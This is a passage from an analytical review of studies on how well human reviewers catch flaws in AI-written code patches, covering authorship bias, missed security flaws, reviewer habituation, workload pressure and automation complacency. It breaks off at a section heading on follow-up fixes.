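Records of actual decisions give some reason to doubt that reviewers demand much evidence. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines fixes by coding agents that were meant to make software faster. It reports no detectable association between whether a fix included a test and whether maintainers merged it. Most of the tests in the merged fixes also passed on the original code, so a pass couldn't show that the fix had worked. Of 30 merged fixes that the researchers measured themselves, nine gave no significant improvement or made the program slower at its main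 task.

A maintainer might have merged one of those nine because the code was cleaner, or might have measured the speed on different work. The sample is also small. But these results fit poorly with the idea that reviewers require strong evidence before accepting AI-written code.

### What reviewers do when they know the author is a machine

An experiment can separate the effect of authorship from that of code quality by showing people the same patch under different author labels. Huang, Leach and colleagues did this with 37 computer science students at the University of Michigan in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (2020). They took 60 real pull requests, mostly from popular open-source projects, and attributed each to a man, a woman or a machine, varying the label between participants. The students lay in a brain scanner and had 25 seconds to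 read each pull request before deciding whether to accept it.

Participants accepted pull requests less often when the label named a machine as the author. They accepted those attributed to women more often and spent less time on them. The code was the same, so the label must have affected their verdicts. Participants acknowledged their bias against machines but not any gender bias.

These were students making quick decisions, though, and the "machine" was an automated repair tool that predated today's language models. Rahman and colleagues describe the effect on acceptance as small, and cite a later experiment by Singh and colleagues in which an AI label had no clear effect on 385 developers' decisions. Reviewers also don't always favor people. *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020), an eye-tracking study of automated repair tools, found that participants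 reviewed code differently depending on where they thought it came from, yet were more comfortable giving a critical task to a repair tool.

Reviewers may accept code less often without getting better at finding flaws. They would get better only if the label made them search harder in the right places.

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) observed how 28 participants from a university community checked and repaired three small Java programs. The programs contained code from GitHub Copilot, which at the time was a tool that suggested code as a programmer typed. The researchers had chosen instructions that led Copilot to make various kinds of mistake, such as giving a lion feathers in a zoo management program. Participants had 20 minutes per program to find and repair the faults. Only half of them knew that Copilot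 had written the code.

Participants who were told the code came from AI did better at checking and repairing it. They searched more and used Copilot more often, but also reported a higher mental workload. Those who weren't told often didn't realize that AI had written the code. Knowing the source therefore seems to have prompted extra effort, which improved the results.

All the AI-written code that Tang and colleagues asked participants to check contained at least one fault, so extra suspicion could only help. In real review, some of the code is sound, and a suspicious reviewer may waste time on it or reject it. The study couldn't measure how often this would happen. Its participants also repaired code instead of deciding whether to approve it, and most were students. The result gives some reason to tell reviewers when code is AI-written, but it isn't evidence that experienced maintainers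 approve fewer flawed patches when they know AI wrote them.

If people often fail to recognize AI-written code, as Tang and colleagues' results suggest, METR's maintainers may have been largely unaware of which patches were AI-written. But METR had told them that some of the patches came from people, which implied that others didn't, and experienced maintainers may recognize the patterns in a model's code better than students do.

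### Do reviewers have a blind spot for duplicated code?

Code that works can still cause trouble if it duplicates something the project already has. When two functions do the same job, a developer who fixes a bug in one may overlook the other. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) argue in *More Code, Less Reuse* that agents often create such duplicates and that reviewers fail to notice them.

They measured duplication in 617 pull requests from one project, crewAI, using the AIDev dataset. A language model converted each function into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that functions with similar purposes would have similar lists even if their wording differed. The score for a pull request was

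max cos(v(f), v(g))

where f is any function that the pull request adds, g is any function already in the project, and v(f) and v(g) are their embeddings. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and lower when they differ. The score therefore reflects the single closest match between new and existing code. Huang and colleagues excluded functions that a developer had only moved or renamed, as far as their software could detect them. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, a statistically significant difference.

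Huang and colleagues then studied the tone of reviewers' comments in a broader set of 3,858 pull requests from popular Python projects. An emotion-recognition model scored each comment for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutrality. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' work scored higher than comments on people's work for neutrality, joy and sadness, and lower for anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Huang and colleagues infer "a reviewer's blind spot" from the greater duplication in agents' code and the fewer hostile comments it received. They think plausible-looking code makes reviewers less careful, so that they check only whether it works.

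The study's results don't establish this. The duplication scores come from one project, the comments come from many, and the study never links the two for individual pull requests. It doesn't show that reviewers let a particular duplicate through, or even that the more repetitive pull requests received friendlier comments.

Tone is also a poor measure of whether a reviewer noticed a problem. The comment "We already have a function for this, please use it" identifies a duplicate exactly, but an emotion model would probably score it as neutral. Reviewers may also see little point in getting angry at a machine. Duma and colleagues found that about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests are instructions to an AI tool, which are likely to be matter-of-fact. The emotion model was trained on general English, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may misread technical discussion.

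The duplication measure may also be inaccurate. Because the score takes the closest match, a pull request that adds more functions has more chances to score highly, and the comparison doesn't adjust for this. Two functions that follow a common pattern but do different jobs can also have similar embeddings. Huang and colleagues checked ten cases by hand to see whether their software had missed moved or renamed functions, but this check doesn't show how many of the high scores came from real duplicates.

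Other evidence suggests that reviewers are at least aware of the problem. Among the 158 respondents in Rahman and colleagues' survey who explained why AI-written code is harder to approve, 27.2% mentioned that it was unnecessarily complex, duplicated or hard to maintain. METR's maintainers also rejected many AI patches over code quality, although METR didn't report how many of those patches were rejected for duplicated code.

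Reviewers could still miss duplicated code for a reason other than misplaced trust. One of Rahman and colleagues' respondents pointed out that duplication is hard to judge when a reviewer sees only the files that changed. The function an agent duplicated may be in a file the patch doesn't change, so a reviewer would have to remember it or search for it. The same would apply to duplicates written by people. To find out whether reviewers are worse at catching agents' duplicates, researchers would need to confirm duplicates in both agents' and people's pull requests and count how often reviewers pointed them out before merging.

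## How many flaws do experienced reviewers miss?

Researchers usually measure miss rates by planting flaws in code and counting how many reviewers notice them. Experienced reviewers often missed flaws that were visible in the code, and the miss rate depended heavily on the kind of flaw. Few of these experiments use AI-written code, and the clearest figures predate coding agents, so the evidence about AI-written patches is mostly indirect.

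### Complex code and incorrect revisions

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an ordinary approval. The researchers asked 385 developers to review a set of changes and accept or reject a proposed revision, which is an edit to part of a patch that someone suggests in response to a reviewer's comment. Sites such as GitHub let people accept a revision in a single step. Some developers saw simpler code and others more complex code, and a label attributed the revision to either a person or an AI.

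The researchers knew which revisions were correct, so they could count how often developers accepted incorrect revisions and rejected correct ones. Developers accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was more complex, which means that complexity raised the miss rate m in the formula for accepted patches. Approval is therefore weaker evidence of correctness for complex code than for simple code, unless reviewers also accept correct revisions of complex code more often, by the same proportion.

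Singh and colleagues had predicted this result because they expected complex code to overload reviewers, who would then rely on rules of thumb or take whatever suggestion was available. That may be what happened, but errors in complex code may also be harder to see, even for a reviewer who is trying just as hard.

Singh and colleagues found no statistically supported effect of the label on decisions or on how complexity affected them, though the experiment may have missed a small effect. Most of the practitioners Rahman and colleagues surveyed said they trust AI-written code less than human-written code, but Singh and colleagues found no sign that knowing the source makes reviewers better at rejecting incorrect code.

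The code's complexity could therefore matter more than the label. Some of Rahman and colleagues' respondents complained that AI-written code is needlessly complex. If agents do write more complex code than people, reviewers may accept more of the agents' mistakes even if they treat code from both alike.

A revision is easier to judge than a whole patch in one respect, because a reviewer's comment has already pointed out the lines to check. A hidden flaw may be in lines that nobody has discussed.

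Case, Ore and Stolee report that students in earlier research were only 44% accurate at judging whether a change preserved a program's behavior. They suspect that the complexity of the tasks made this figure artificially low. The figure shouldn't be applied to professionals, but the suspected effect of complexity is another reason to expect a miss rate to depend on the code researchers choose.

### Planted security flaws

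In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) counted how many reviewers noticed particular flaws. The 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, reviewed a patch online. It was about 140 lines of Java and added a feature for managing employees' vacations. Participants knew that the researchers wanted to improve code review, but not that the study was about security.

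Each participant's patch had one of two security flaws, assigned at random. Both came from failing to check what a user enters:

- In the SQL injection version, the program put a user's text directly into a database command, which a malicious user could exploit to change what the command does. Textbooks often use this flaw as an example.
- In the other version, the program didn't check that the number of extra vacation days an employee wanted to buy was positive. An employee who entered a negative number would receive money instead of paying it.

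Both versions also had an ordinary bug that appeared only in an unusual case. The researchers included it partly to check whether participants were taking the task seriously.

| Planted flaw | Reviewers who saw it | Noticed it | Missed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 28 (35%) |
| Unchecked negative number | 66 | 14 (21%) | 52 (79%) |
| Ordinary bug in an unusual case | 146 | 76 (52%) | 70 (48%) |

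The two security flaws have the same underlying cause and similar remedies, yet reviewers were about three times as likely to notice the famous one. Braz and colleagues say seven times more likely, but that is the odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when the probabilities are this high.

Reviewers who caught the SQL injection often said it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. Those who caught the negative number mostly credited a general habit, such as checking everything a user can enter. Familiarity with a flaw seems to help reviewers recognize it, but doesn't necessarily help them find a different flaw with the same cause.

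Some participants missed the security flaw because they were looking for something else. One said they had at first been looking "mainly for good programming practices". But 60 of the 146 still hadn't found the flaw even after the researchers warned them that the code contained a vulnerability. Some of them had never learned about that kind of flaw, and others mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

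Braz and colleagues found no significant association between noticing the ordinary bug and noticing the security flaw. A comment that identifies a real bug shows that the reviewer read at least part of the code closely, but this experiment gives us no reason to assume that they would also have caught other flaws.

In an earlier experiment, which Braz and colleagues cite for its relatively low detection rate, researchers hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three types, including SQL injection, and no developer found all seven. Unlike Braz and colleagues' participants on their first reading, these developers knew the review was about security, so forgetting about security can't explain what they missed.

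Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities in that experiment also tended to report more false ones. Some of the difference between reviewers may therefore have been in how readily they reported problems rather than how well they recognized them. A reviewer who objects more readily catches more flaws but also rejects more sound patches, so this readiness doesn't by itself make the reviewer's approval better evidence that a patch is sound.

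### Does experience help?

The evidence that experts miss fewer flaws is mixed. In the experiment with 30 hired developers, more experience did not necessarily make a reviewer more accurate or effective. Braz and colleagues found no significant association between noticing the security flaw on the first reading and years of experience, either as a professional developer or with Java.

Participants' regular habits were a better predictor of whether they would notice the flaw. Those who had reviewed code more often in the past year were more likely to notice it, as were those who said they actively think about vulnerabilities when writing code. Among participants who saw the SQL injection, those who were familiar with vulnerabilities, had taken security courses or kept up with security news were also more likely to notice it, at least when the researchers tested each factor separately.

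These associations don't show that more reviewing makes someone better at it, because developers who already care about flaws may choose to review more. Years of experience showed no clear effect, but the statistical model could easily have missed a moderate benefit because it had two dozen variables, some of them overlapping, and only 146 participants. The results do show that a long career is a poor substitute for evidence about whether a reviewer can find a particular kind of flaw.

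Experience also may not stop programmers from being influenced by how code looks. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) asked 173 programmers to solve a programming puzzle, first alone and then with an optional AI-written solution. Only some of the solutions included AI-written comments explaining the code. The researchers measured how closely each programmer's final answer resembled the AI's solution. Comments significantly affected how much of the solution programmers adopted, regardless of their expertise.

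The experiment shows that comments influence whether even skilled programmers use code, which is a concern because an agent can write a fluent explanation for code that is wrong. It doesn't show that comments cause people to miss flaws, because adopting more of a solution isn't a mistake if the solution is right, and good comments make code easier to check.

### Experiments with AI-written code

None of these experiments shows how often professional reviewers accept flawed patches written by a current coding agent. Few studies come close. Rahman and colleagues' survey paper compares eight earlier studies of how people trust, validate or review AI-generated code. Only one, by Singh and colleagues, examined whether developers accepted correct and incorrect changes. The others examined topics such as the tone and length of review discussions, how participants repaired faulty code, or what practitioners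 say they need.

Research on code review has long been limited by how few professionals take part. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) lists earlier controlled experiments, including one with 18 students and another with 183. A third had 85 participants, 57 of them practitioners, and each reviewed only one change.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment with professionals. In October and November 2025, 447 Microsoft software engineers reviewed the same four short pieces of code. Three came from earlier studies and contained eight planted bugs in total. The fourth was an AI-written tic-tac-toe program with no planted bugs. The researchers randomly assigned each piece of code a statement that its author had or hadn't used AI, and a junior or senior job title for the author.

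The statement about AI had no detectable effect on how engineers rated the code or its author. Almost all the engineers (97.8%) themselves used AI to write code, which may explain why they didn't hold it against others. Some may also have overlooked the statement, which was a single sentence in the description of the change.

Engineers rated the same buggy code as better, more readable and more secure when its supposed author had a senior job title. The effect was small, at about 0.15 standard deviations on a combined scale, but it shows that a favorable opinion of a patch can partly reflect the author's standing. This could be a problem when an agent submits its work from a senior engineer's account, since reviewers may rate the agent's code more highly because of the engineer's seniority.

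Butler and colleagues measured ratings and counted comments, but neither gives a miss rate. A reviewer might rate code poorly without finding its bugs, or leave a comment about something else. Some engineers initially left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study, the researchers began requiring at least one. They analyzed the voluntary and required comments separately, and the author's title didn't affect the number of either.

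The person who accepts AI-written code is often the one who asked for it, and may be too confident in it. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 participants did security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more confident that it was secure. The participants were writing code, not reviewing a finished patch, so the experiment doesn't give a miss rate either. But a developer who checks an agent's work before submitting it is in a similar position, and public records suggest that this developer is often the only human reviewer.

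### What a measured rate implies for accepted patches

Braz and colleagues recorded whether reviewers noticed a flaw, not whether they would have accepted the patch. To turn their figures into a miss rate, suppose that reviewers who notice the flaw always refuse the patch, and that those who overlook it accept the patch as often as they would accept a sound one. If u is the share of reviewers who overlook the flaw, then m = ua. When we substitute this into the formula for the flawed share among accepted patches, a cancels out:

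pu / (pu + 1 - p)

The table applies this to the two security flaws. The starting shares are invented, and "flawed" here means having that particular flaw.

| Share of patches with the flaw before review | Share among accepted patches if u = 0.35 (SQL injection) | Share among accepted patches if u = 0.79 (negative number) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 8.0% | 16.5% |
| 50% | 25.9% | 44.1% |

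Under these assumptions, a reviewer's approval is fairly good evidence that a patch doesn't contain the SQL injection, but weak evidence that it doesn't contain the negative-number flaw. Approval reduces the odds of the SQL injection by 65% and the odds of the negative-number flaw by only 21%. If a fifth of patches had the negative-number flaw before review, about a sixth of the accepted ones would still have it.

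The 79% figure comes from only 66 people. By the usual formula for sampling error, the true share for similar reviewers could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 89%. If 20% of patches had the flaw before review, between 15% and 18% of accepted patches would have it. These ranges account only for chance in who took part, not for how results might differ with other programs or flaws.

The assumptions may fail too. A reviewer who notices a flaw may still approve the patch and ask the author to fix the flaw later. A reviewer who overlooks the security flaw may reject the patch because of the ordinary bug, which would lower the miss rate on the first submission. But if the author fixes only that bug and resubmits the patch, the security flaw will remain, and the reviewer may have little reason to look for it again.

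We can't tell from this what share of AI-written patches have flaws after approval. The starting shares in the table are invented, and the miss rates for flaws the researchers planted may not apply to an agent's accidental flaws or to flaws that an author has tried to hide.

### Would reviewers do better on their own projects?

An obvious objection is that reviewers in experiments work under artificial conditions. They don't know the project, can't rely on its tests, and won't face the consequences if the code fails. A maintainer who has worked on a payroll system for years might immediately see that a change breaks a rule about holidays, while an outsider couldn't know the rule exists.

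Project knowledge probably helps with flaws like that one. It is less likely to explain the misses in Braz and colleagues' experiment, because they designed the patch so that everything needed to find either security flaw was visible. A reviewer only had to ask what would happen if a user entered something unexpected. The patch was also short. Braz and colleagues note that reviewers might perform differently on larger changes or on changes that address several issues, since these are more demanding to review.

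Automated tests would stop some flawed patches before review, but wouldn't necessarily help reviewers catch the rest. For example, a test would catch the negative-number flaw only if someone had thought to try a negative number, and a reviewer who hasn't thought of it may not notice the test is missing.

A more serious objection is that participants had little at stake, only a five-dollar donation to charity. Braz and colleagues acknowledge that people may pay more attention to their own projects because more depends on the result. But participants had chosen to take part, and the researchers excluded people who rushed or admitted not taking the task seriously, leaving 146 of the 194 who started. Ordinary projects don't screen out careless reviews this way, and their reviewers have deadlines and their own work to finish.

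Reviewers who care about a project may still not think about security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, of whom 105 worked on security-sensitive software. Only nine mentioned security when asked what they focus on during review, but after the researchers brought it up, 111 said they always consider it. Some may have thought it too obvious to mention, but the gap also fits the experiment, in which some reviewers noticed a vulnerability only after being told to look for one.

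Real projects provide a partial check on the experiments, because their reviewers have the knowledge, tests and stake in the code that reviewers in experiments lack. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), who studied Google's open-source operating system Chromium OS, note that many open-source projects with mandatory review still discover large numbers of vulnerabilities after release. Reviewers therefore miss flaws outside experiments too, but this evidence doesn't provide a miss rate. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered, and reviewers on a large project could miss many flaws while catching most of them.

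Braz and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects which concluded that code review reduces security bugs. Other studies they cite have conflicting results on whether more reviews and reviewers make software more secure. Projects differ in many ways besides how they review code, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of an individual approval.

Experiments may even overstate how well reviewers catch flaws in everyday work. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, each participant reviewed only one patch, and every patch contained flaws. A maintainer may read dozens of sound patches before a flawed one arrives, and by then may be reading less carefully.

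## Do reviewers check less carefully as they review more AI-written changes?

A reviewer might read the fiftieth patch less carefully than the first for at least three reasons. Tiredness builds up within a session and should wear off with rest. Pressure from a growing queue affects every patch in it, whoever wrote it. Habituation builds up over weeks or months as one patch after another seems fine, and it could happen even to a rested reviewer with nothing else waiting. Any of these could make reviewers miss a larger share of defects, but records of real reviews rarely show which one is responsible.

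There is some evidence that reviewers tire within a single pull request. *First Come First Served* (2022) found that files shown later in a pull request receive fewer comments. In a related experiment, the researchers planted two defects in different files and swapped the files' positions for some participants. Participants spent less time on the last file than on the first. Tiredness could explain this, but so could reviewers starting carefully and then hurrying to finish. *Towards debiasing code review support* (2024) lists a large number of assigned reviews and working at the end of the day among the triggers of decision fatigue, so a long queue may also tire reviewers.

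Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, asked developers at a large software company about both problems. They interviewed 24 and then surveyed 2,590, though only about 240 to 320 answered each question about what had changed since AI-assisted coding arrived. Of those who answered, 42% said they felt more pressure to review quickly, while 13% felt less. Some 47% said they more often gave a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19% did so less often. And 56% agreed that review drained them more than before.

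These are people's own impressions, and reviewers may partly be changing what they look for. In the same survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted toward broader concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem. That may be a sensible use of limited time, but it could leave less attention for a hidden flaw in a single line.

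### Changes among 400 repeat reviewers

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for habituation by comparing reviewers with their own earlier behavior. They studied 400 people from the AIDev dataset who had each reviewed at least ten agent-authored pull requests in the first seven months of 2025. These people had submitted 11,429 reviews, with a median of 17 each. The researchers compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. They also divided the reviews into ten groups, from each person's first tenth to their last.

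| Measure | Earlier | Later | Groups compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews that approved | 30.1% | 36.8% | Halves |
| Reviews that approved | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenths |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenths |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenths |
| Words of inline comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 | First and last tenths |
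| Median hours from opening to review | 3.9 | 13.5 | Halves |

Inline comments are comments attached to particular lines of code. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest didn't change.

The time in the last row is measured from when someone opens the pull request, so 13.5 hours could be 13 hours of waiting and half an hour of reading. The increase therefore doesn't show that reviewers read more slowly or carefully. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had accumulated a backlog or given agents' pull requests lower priority, or that agents had started submitting them at different times of day. They conclude that reviewers spent less time actively inspecting code, but this conclusion depends on the drop in comments because the data doesn't include reading time.

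The approval rate is also hard to interpret because it counts reviews rather than patches. In the first tenth, about 61% of reviews neither approved the patch nor requested changes. A reviewer who comments three times before approving a patch has an approval rate of 25%, while one who comments twice before approving has a rate of 33%, though both accepted the patch. Some of the rise could therefore come from shorter discussions rather than from reviewers accepting more patches.

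One alternative explanation that Yu and colleagues tested is that reviewers became more lenient in general, in which case they should also have approved more human-authored pull requests. Between January and July 2025, the share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.7% to 41.7% for agents' pull requests, while for people's it fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. This makes general leniency an unlikely explanation. However, the comparison pools many reviewers, and too few had reviewed enough pull requests of both kinds to repeat it for individual reviewers.

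Approval may have risen because the agents improved. Among reviewers who handled several agents' work, the approval rate rose by about nine or ten percentage points for each of Codex, Copilot and Devin. Yu and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that the reviewers had changed, since one agent's improvement wouldn't affect the others. But all of the agents received updates during 2025, and simultaneous improvement would produce much the same pattern. The median size of a pull request stayed flat, which rules out a drift toward smaller changes, but the changes could still have become better.

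The researchers also tried to separate a reviewer's experience from time, and found that approval changed with experience. I expect this is hard to establish from so few reviews per person, because each review both adds to a reviewer's experience and comes later in the year.

### Habituation or justified trust

Yu and colleagues offer three explanations for the overall pattern:

- Reviewers learned from experience that the agents' patches were usually good, and reasonably became readier to approve them.
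- A growing backlog delayed reviews, and reviewers eventually dealt with it by approving.
- Reviewers inspected patches less closely after many good experiences, which is habituation.

They found little support for the second explanation, since longer waits had only a weak, statistically insignificant association with approval. They favor the third because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more patches but still inspect them as closely as before.

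This argument relies on comments as a measure of effort, but the number of comments also depends on how many problems there are to report. If the code improves, a reviewer who reads just as closely will have less to say. Approvals also tend to need fewer comments than requests for changes, so the two measures could change together under any of the three explanations.

Whether the extra trust is justified depends on the code. An invented example shows how little we can learn about this from the approval rate. Suppose each review decides whether to accept one patch, and a reviewer initially accepts about 30% of 1,000 patches. The last three rows show different ways that rate could rise to about 37%.

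| Situation | Flawed patches submitted | Flawed patches accepted | Sound patches accepted | Flawed share among accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 400 | 32 | 270 | 10.6% |
| The code improves | 225 | 18 | 349 | 4.9% |
| The reviewer fusses less over sound patches | 400 | 32 | 336 | 8.7% |
| The reviewer misses more flaws | 400 | 98 | 270 | 26.6% |

Approval rises equally in all three cases, but the accepted code gets better in two of them and much worse in the other. To distinguish the cases, researchers would need to estimate how many patches were flawed, either by assessing them before review or by tracking defects that surfaced later. Yu and colleagues had neither measure, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. Habituation and justified trust could also occur together if better code led reviewers to relax more than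 the improvement warranted.

Reviewers have a similar problem when they judge their own trust. A reviewer who misses many flaws can still build up a reassuring record if nobody has found those flaws yet. Many reviewers say they are more cautious with AI-written code, but they may not notice their own attention slipping. Projects also began to review a larger share of agents' merged pull requests after mid-2025, so reviewers could have covered more patches while paying less attention to each one.

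### The language of review comments

If reviewers were becoming careless, their comments might become vaguer or more repetitive. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, tested this on 10,104 inline comments from the same group of reviewers. They measured the variety of words, how predictable the words were, how often comments referred to specific code, and whether they asked for something to be done. None of these measures declined significantly as reviewers gained experience. The average comment was 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last.

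The reviewers left fewer comments, but their comments were about as detailed as before. This is some evidence against a general decline in care. It doesn't rule one out, because the analysis of comments misses reviewers who skim a patch and write nothing.

Yu, Liu and Zhang found that individual reviewers' comments changed over time. They used a language model to represent each comment as a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, then compared the average of each reviewer's earlier comments with the average of their later ones. The distance between the two averages was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when the researchers shuffled each reviewer's comments at random. But reviewers changed in different directions, with no shared drift toward less informative comments.

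The researchers describe this as a change in personal style, but it could also reflect a change of subject. Someone who reviews database code in March and a login page in June will write different comments even if they are equally careful both times. Shuffling mixes the two subjects, so the real distance would look large by comparison.

Changes in approval rates also tended to come before changes in how often comments referred to specific code, so comment language seems unlikely to predict that a reviewer will become more lenient. The study uses the same reviews as the first one, so its finding that approval rose isn't independent confirmation. Like the first study, it has no data on defects after merging.

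### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows the pressure from a growing queue more clearly. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

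The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Review changed in several ways:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
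| Automated review by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for detailed review and to have approved the extra work without comment. In total, the number of reviews with comments grew by about two-thirds, but their share nearly halved. The number of pull requests with no human review grew about ninefold.

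Part of the fall in human review was a company policy decision, because late in the period the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Waiting times also rose. The slowest tenth of pull requests with commented reviews took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. This supports the idea that the longer delays in the AIDev data could have been time spent in a queue.

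He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labeled as AI-authored were no less likely to receive a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. If reviewers had become habituated to AI-written code specifically, they should have treated it more lightly than other code. The company's labels may not be reliable, and the study didn't track how reviewers changed with exposure to AI-written code. Still, the results suggest that review thinned mainly because there was more to review.

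The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a revert requires someone to notice a problem and choose to undo the patch instead of repairing it. The revert rate is 2% if 5% of merged patches are flawed and developers revert 40% of those, but it is also 2% if 10% are flawed and developers revert only 20% of them. Developers who read less of the code might well notice fewer of its problems, so the slight fall doesn't establish that lighter review did no harm.

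A steady revert rate also hides growth in the total number of reverts. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, though pull requests overall grew faster. Slow-acting defects and security holes may not lead to a revert for months, if ever, and code that is merely hard to maintain may stay in place indefinitely.

### Longer queues and missed bugs

An older study, *Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015), connects reviewers' workload to defects more directly, though for human-written code. It examined 28,127 reviews of changes that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, added to its code in 2013. For each later bug fix, the researchers traced the lines it had removed or altered to the change that had last touched them. If a reviewer had approved that change, they counted the review as having missed a bug.

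By this method, 54% of reviews had missed a bug. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers treated every entry in Mozilla's tracking system as a bug, and some were requests for new features. It also estimates the share of accepted patches that were flawed, not how often reviewers missed a bug when there was one.

Reviewers with more pending requests were more likely to approve a change that later needed a fix, even after the researchers adjusted for the size of the change and other factors. The association was statistically significant but small. Assuming the model used natural logarithms, doubling a long queue would add about one percentage point to the chance of missing a bug across Mozilla, and about three points for Firefox on Android. The size of the change mattered considerably more.

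Kononenko and colleagues found that people who had completed more reviews were slightly less likely to miss bugs, whereas we might expect the opposite if repeated reviewing made people careless. But they compared different people and didn't follow each one over time, so better reviewers may have done more reviews. These reviewers also didn't face a stream of changes from one seemingly reliable machine.

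### Rare targets and reliable machines

Psychologists have studied two effects that could make habituation worse as agents improve. The first is that people miss targets more often when the targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task run by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of the images contained a target as when half did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

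Training doesn't prevent the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that researchers have found it in radiologists and airport screeners and that it is hard to reduce. Cox (2026) explains in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that people searching for rare targets appear to give up sooner, and that they also raise fewer false alarms, which suggests that they demand stronger evidence before reporting a target.

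In code review, this would mean accepting more of both the flawed and the sound patches. Suppose an agent improves and the share of its patches that are flawed falls from 20% to 1%. Meanwhile, the reviewer's miss rate rises from 0.20 to 0.80, and the reviewer still accepts 80% of sound patches. The flawed share among accepted patches falls from 5.9% to 1%. The accepted code is much better than before, but the reviewer now accepts flawed and sound patches at the same rate, so approval is no longer evidence that a patch is sound.

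It isn't clear how well the effect carries over to code. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes tasks in which a signal appears briefly from screening tasks, in which the image stays until the viewer moves on. Code review is more like screening, since the patch stays visible. But a reviewer often has to work out what code will do, and a flaw may have no distinctive appearance. Some of the effect in image searches also comes from a habit of answering "absent" too quickly, which may matter less when a decision takes half an hour.

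Neither Braz and colleagues nor Butler and colleagues varied how common flaws were, so their experiments don't test for this effect in code review. A direct test would give reviewers long runs of patches, with flaws common in some runs and rare in others, and compare the share of flaws they missed.

The second effect is automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less closely when it has been reliable. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants handled flight-simulation tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. They missed more of the system's failures when its reliability had been constant than when it had varied. They caught many more failures when watching the system was their only task.

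*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. Ordinary code review happens under similar conditions, since developers fit it around their own work. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 28% of respondents said that reviewing affected their other responsibilities at least half the time.

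The evidence from programming is still indirect. *The Vibe Paradox* (2026) used recordings of brain activity to study people programming with an AI agent. Those who used the agent on an older codebase, which they knew least, reported more trust in AI than the other participants, and the study interprets this as consistent with complacency. But they were producing code rather than reviewing finished patches, and their greater trust doesn't show that they missed more flaws. The AIDev studies followed real reviewers but had no data on which patches were flawed, so they couldn't measure missed flaws either.

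## What happens to AI-written code after it is accepted?

Researchers can identify some flawed patches after they are merged by checking whether anyone later repaired, undid or rewrote them. Other researchers have scanned merged code for suspicious patterns. Both methods miss some flaws and flag some code that isn't flawed.

### Follow-up fixes and reverts

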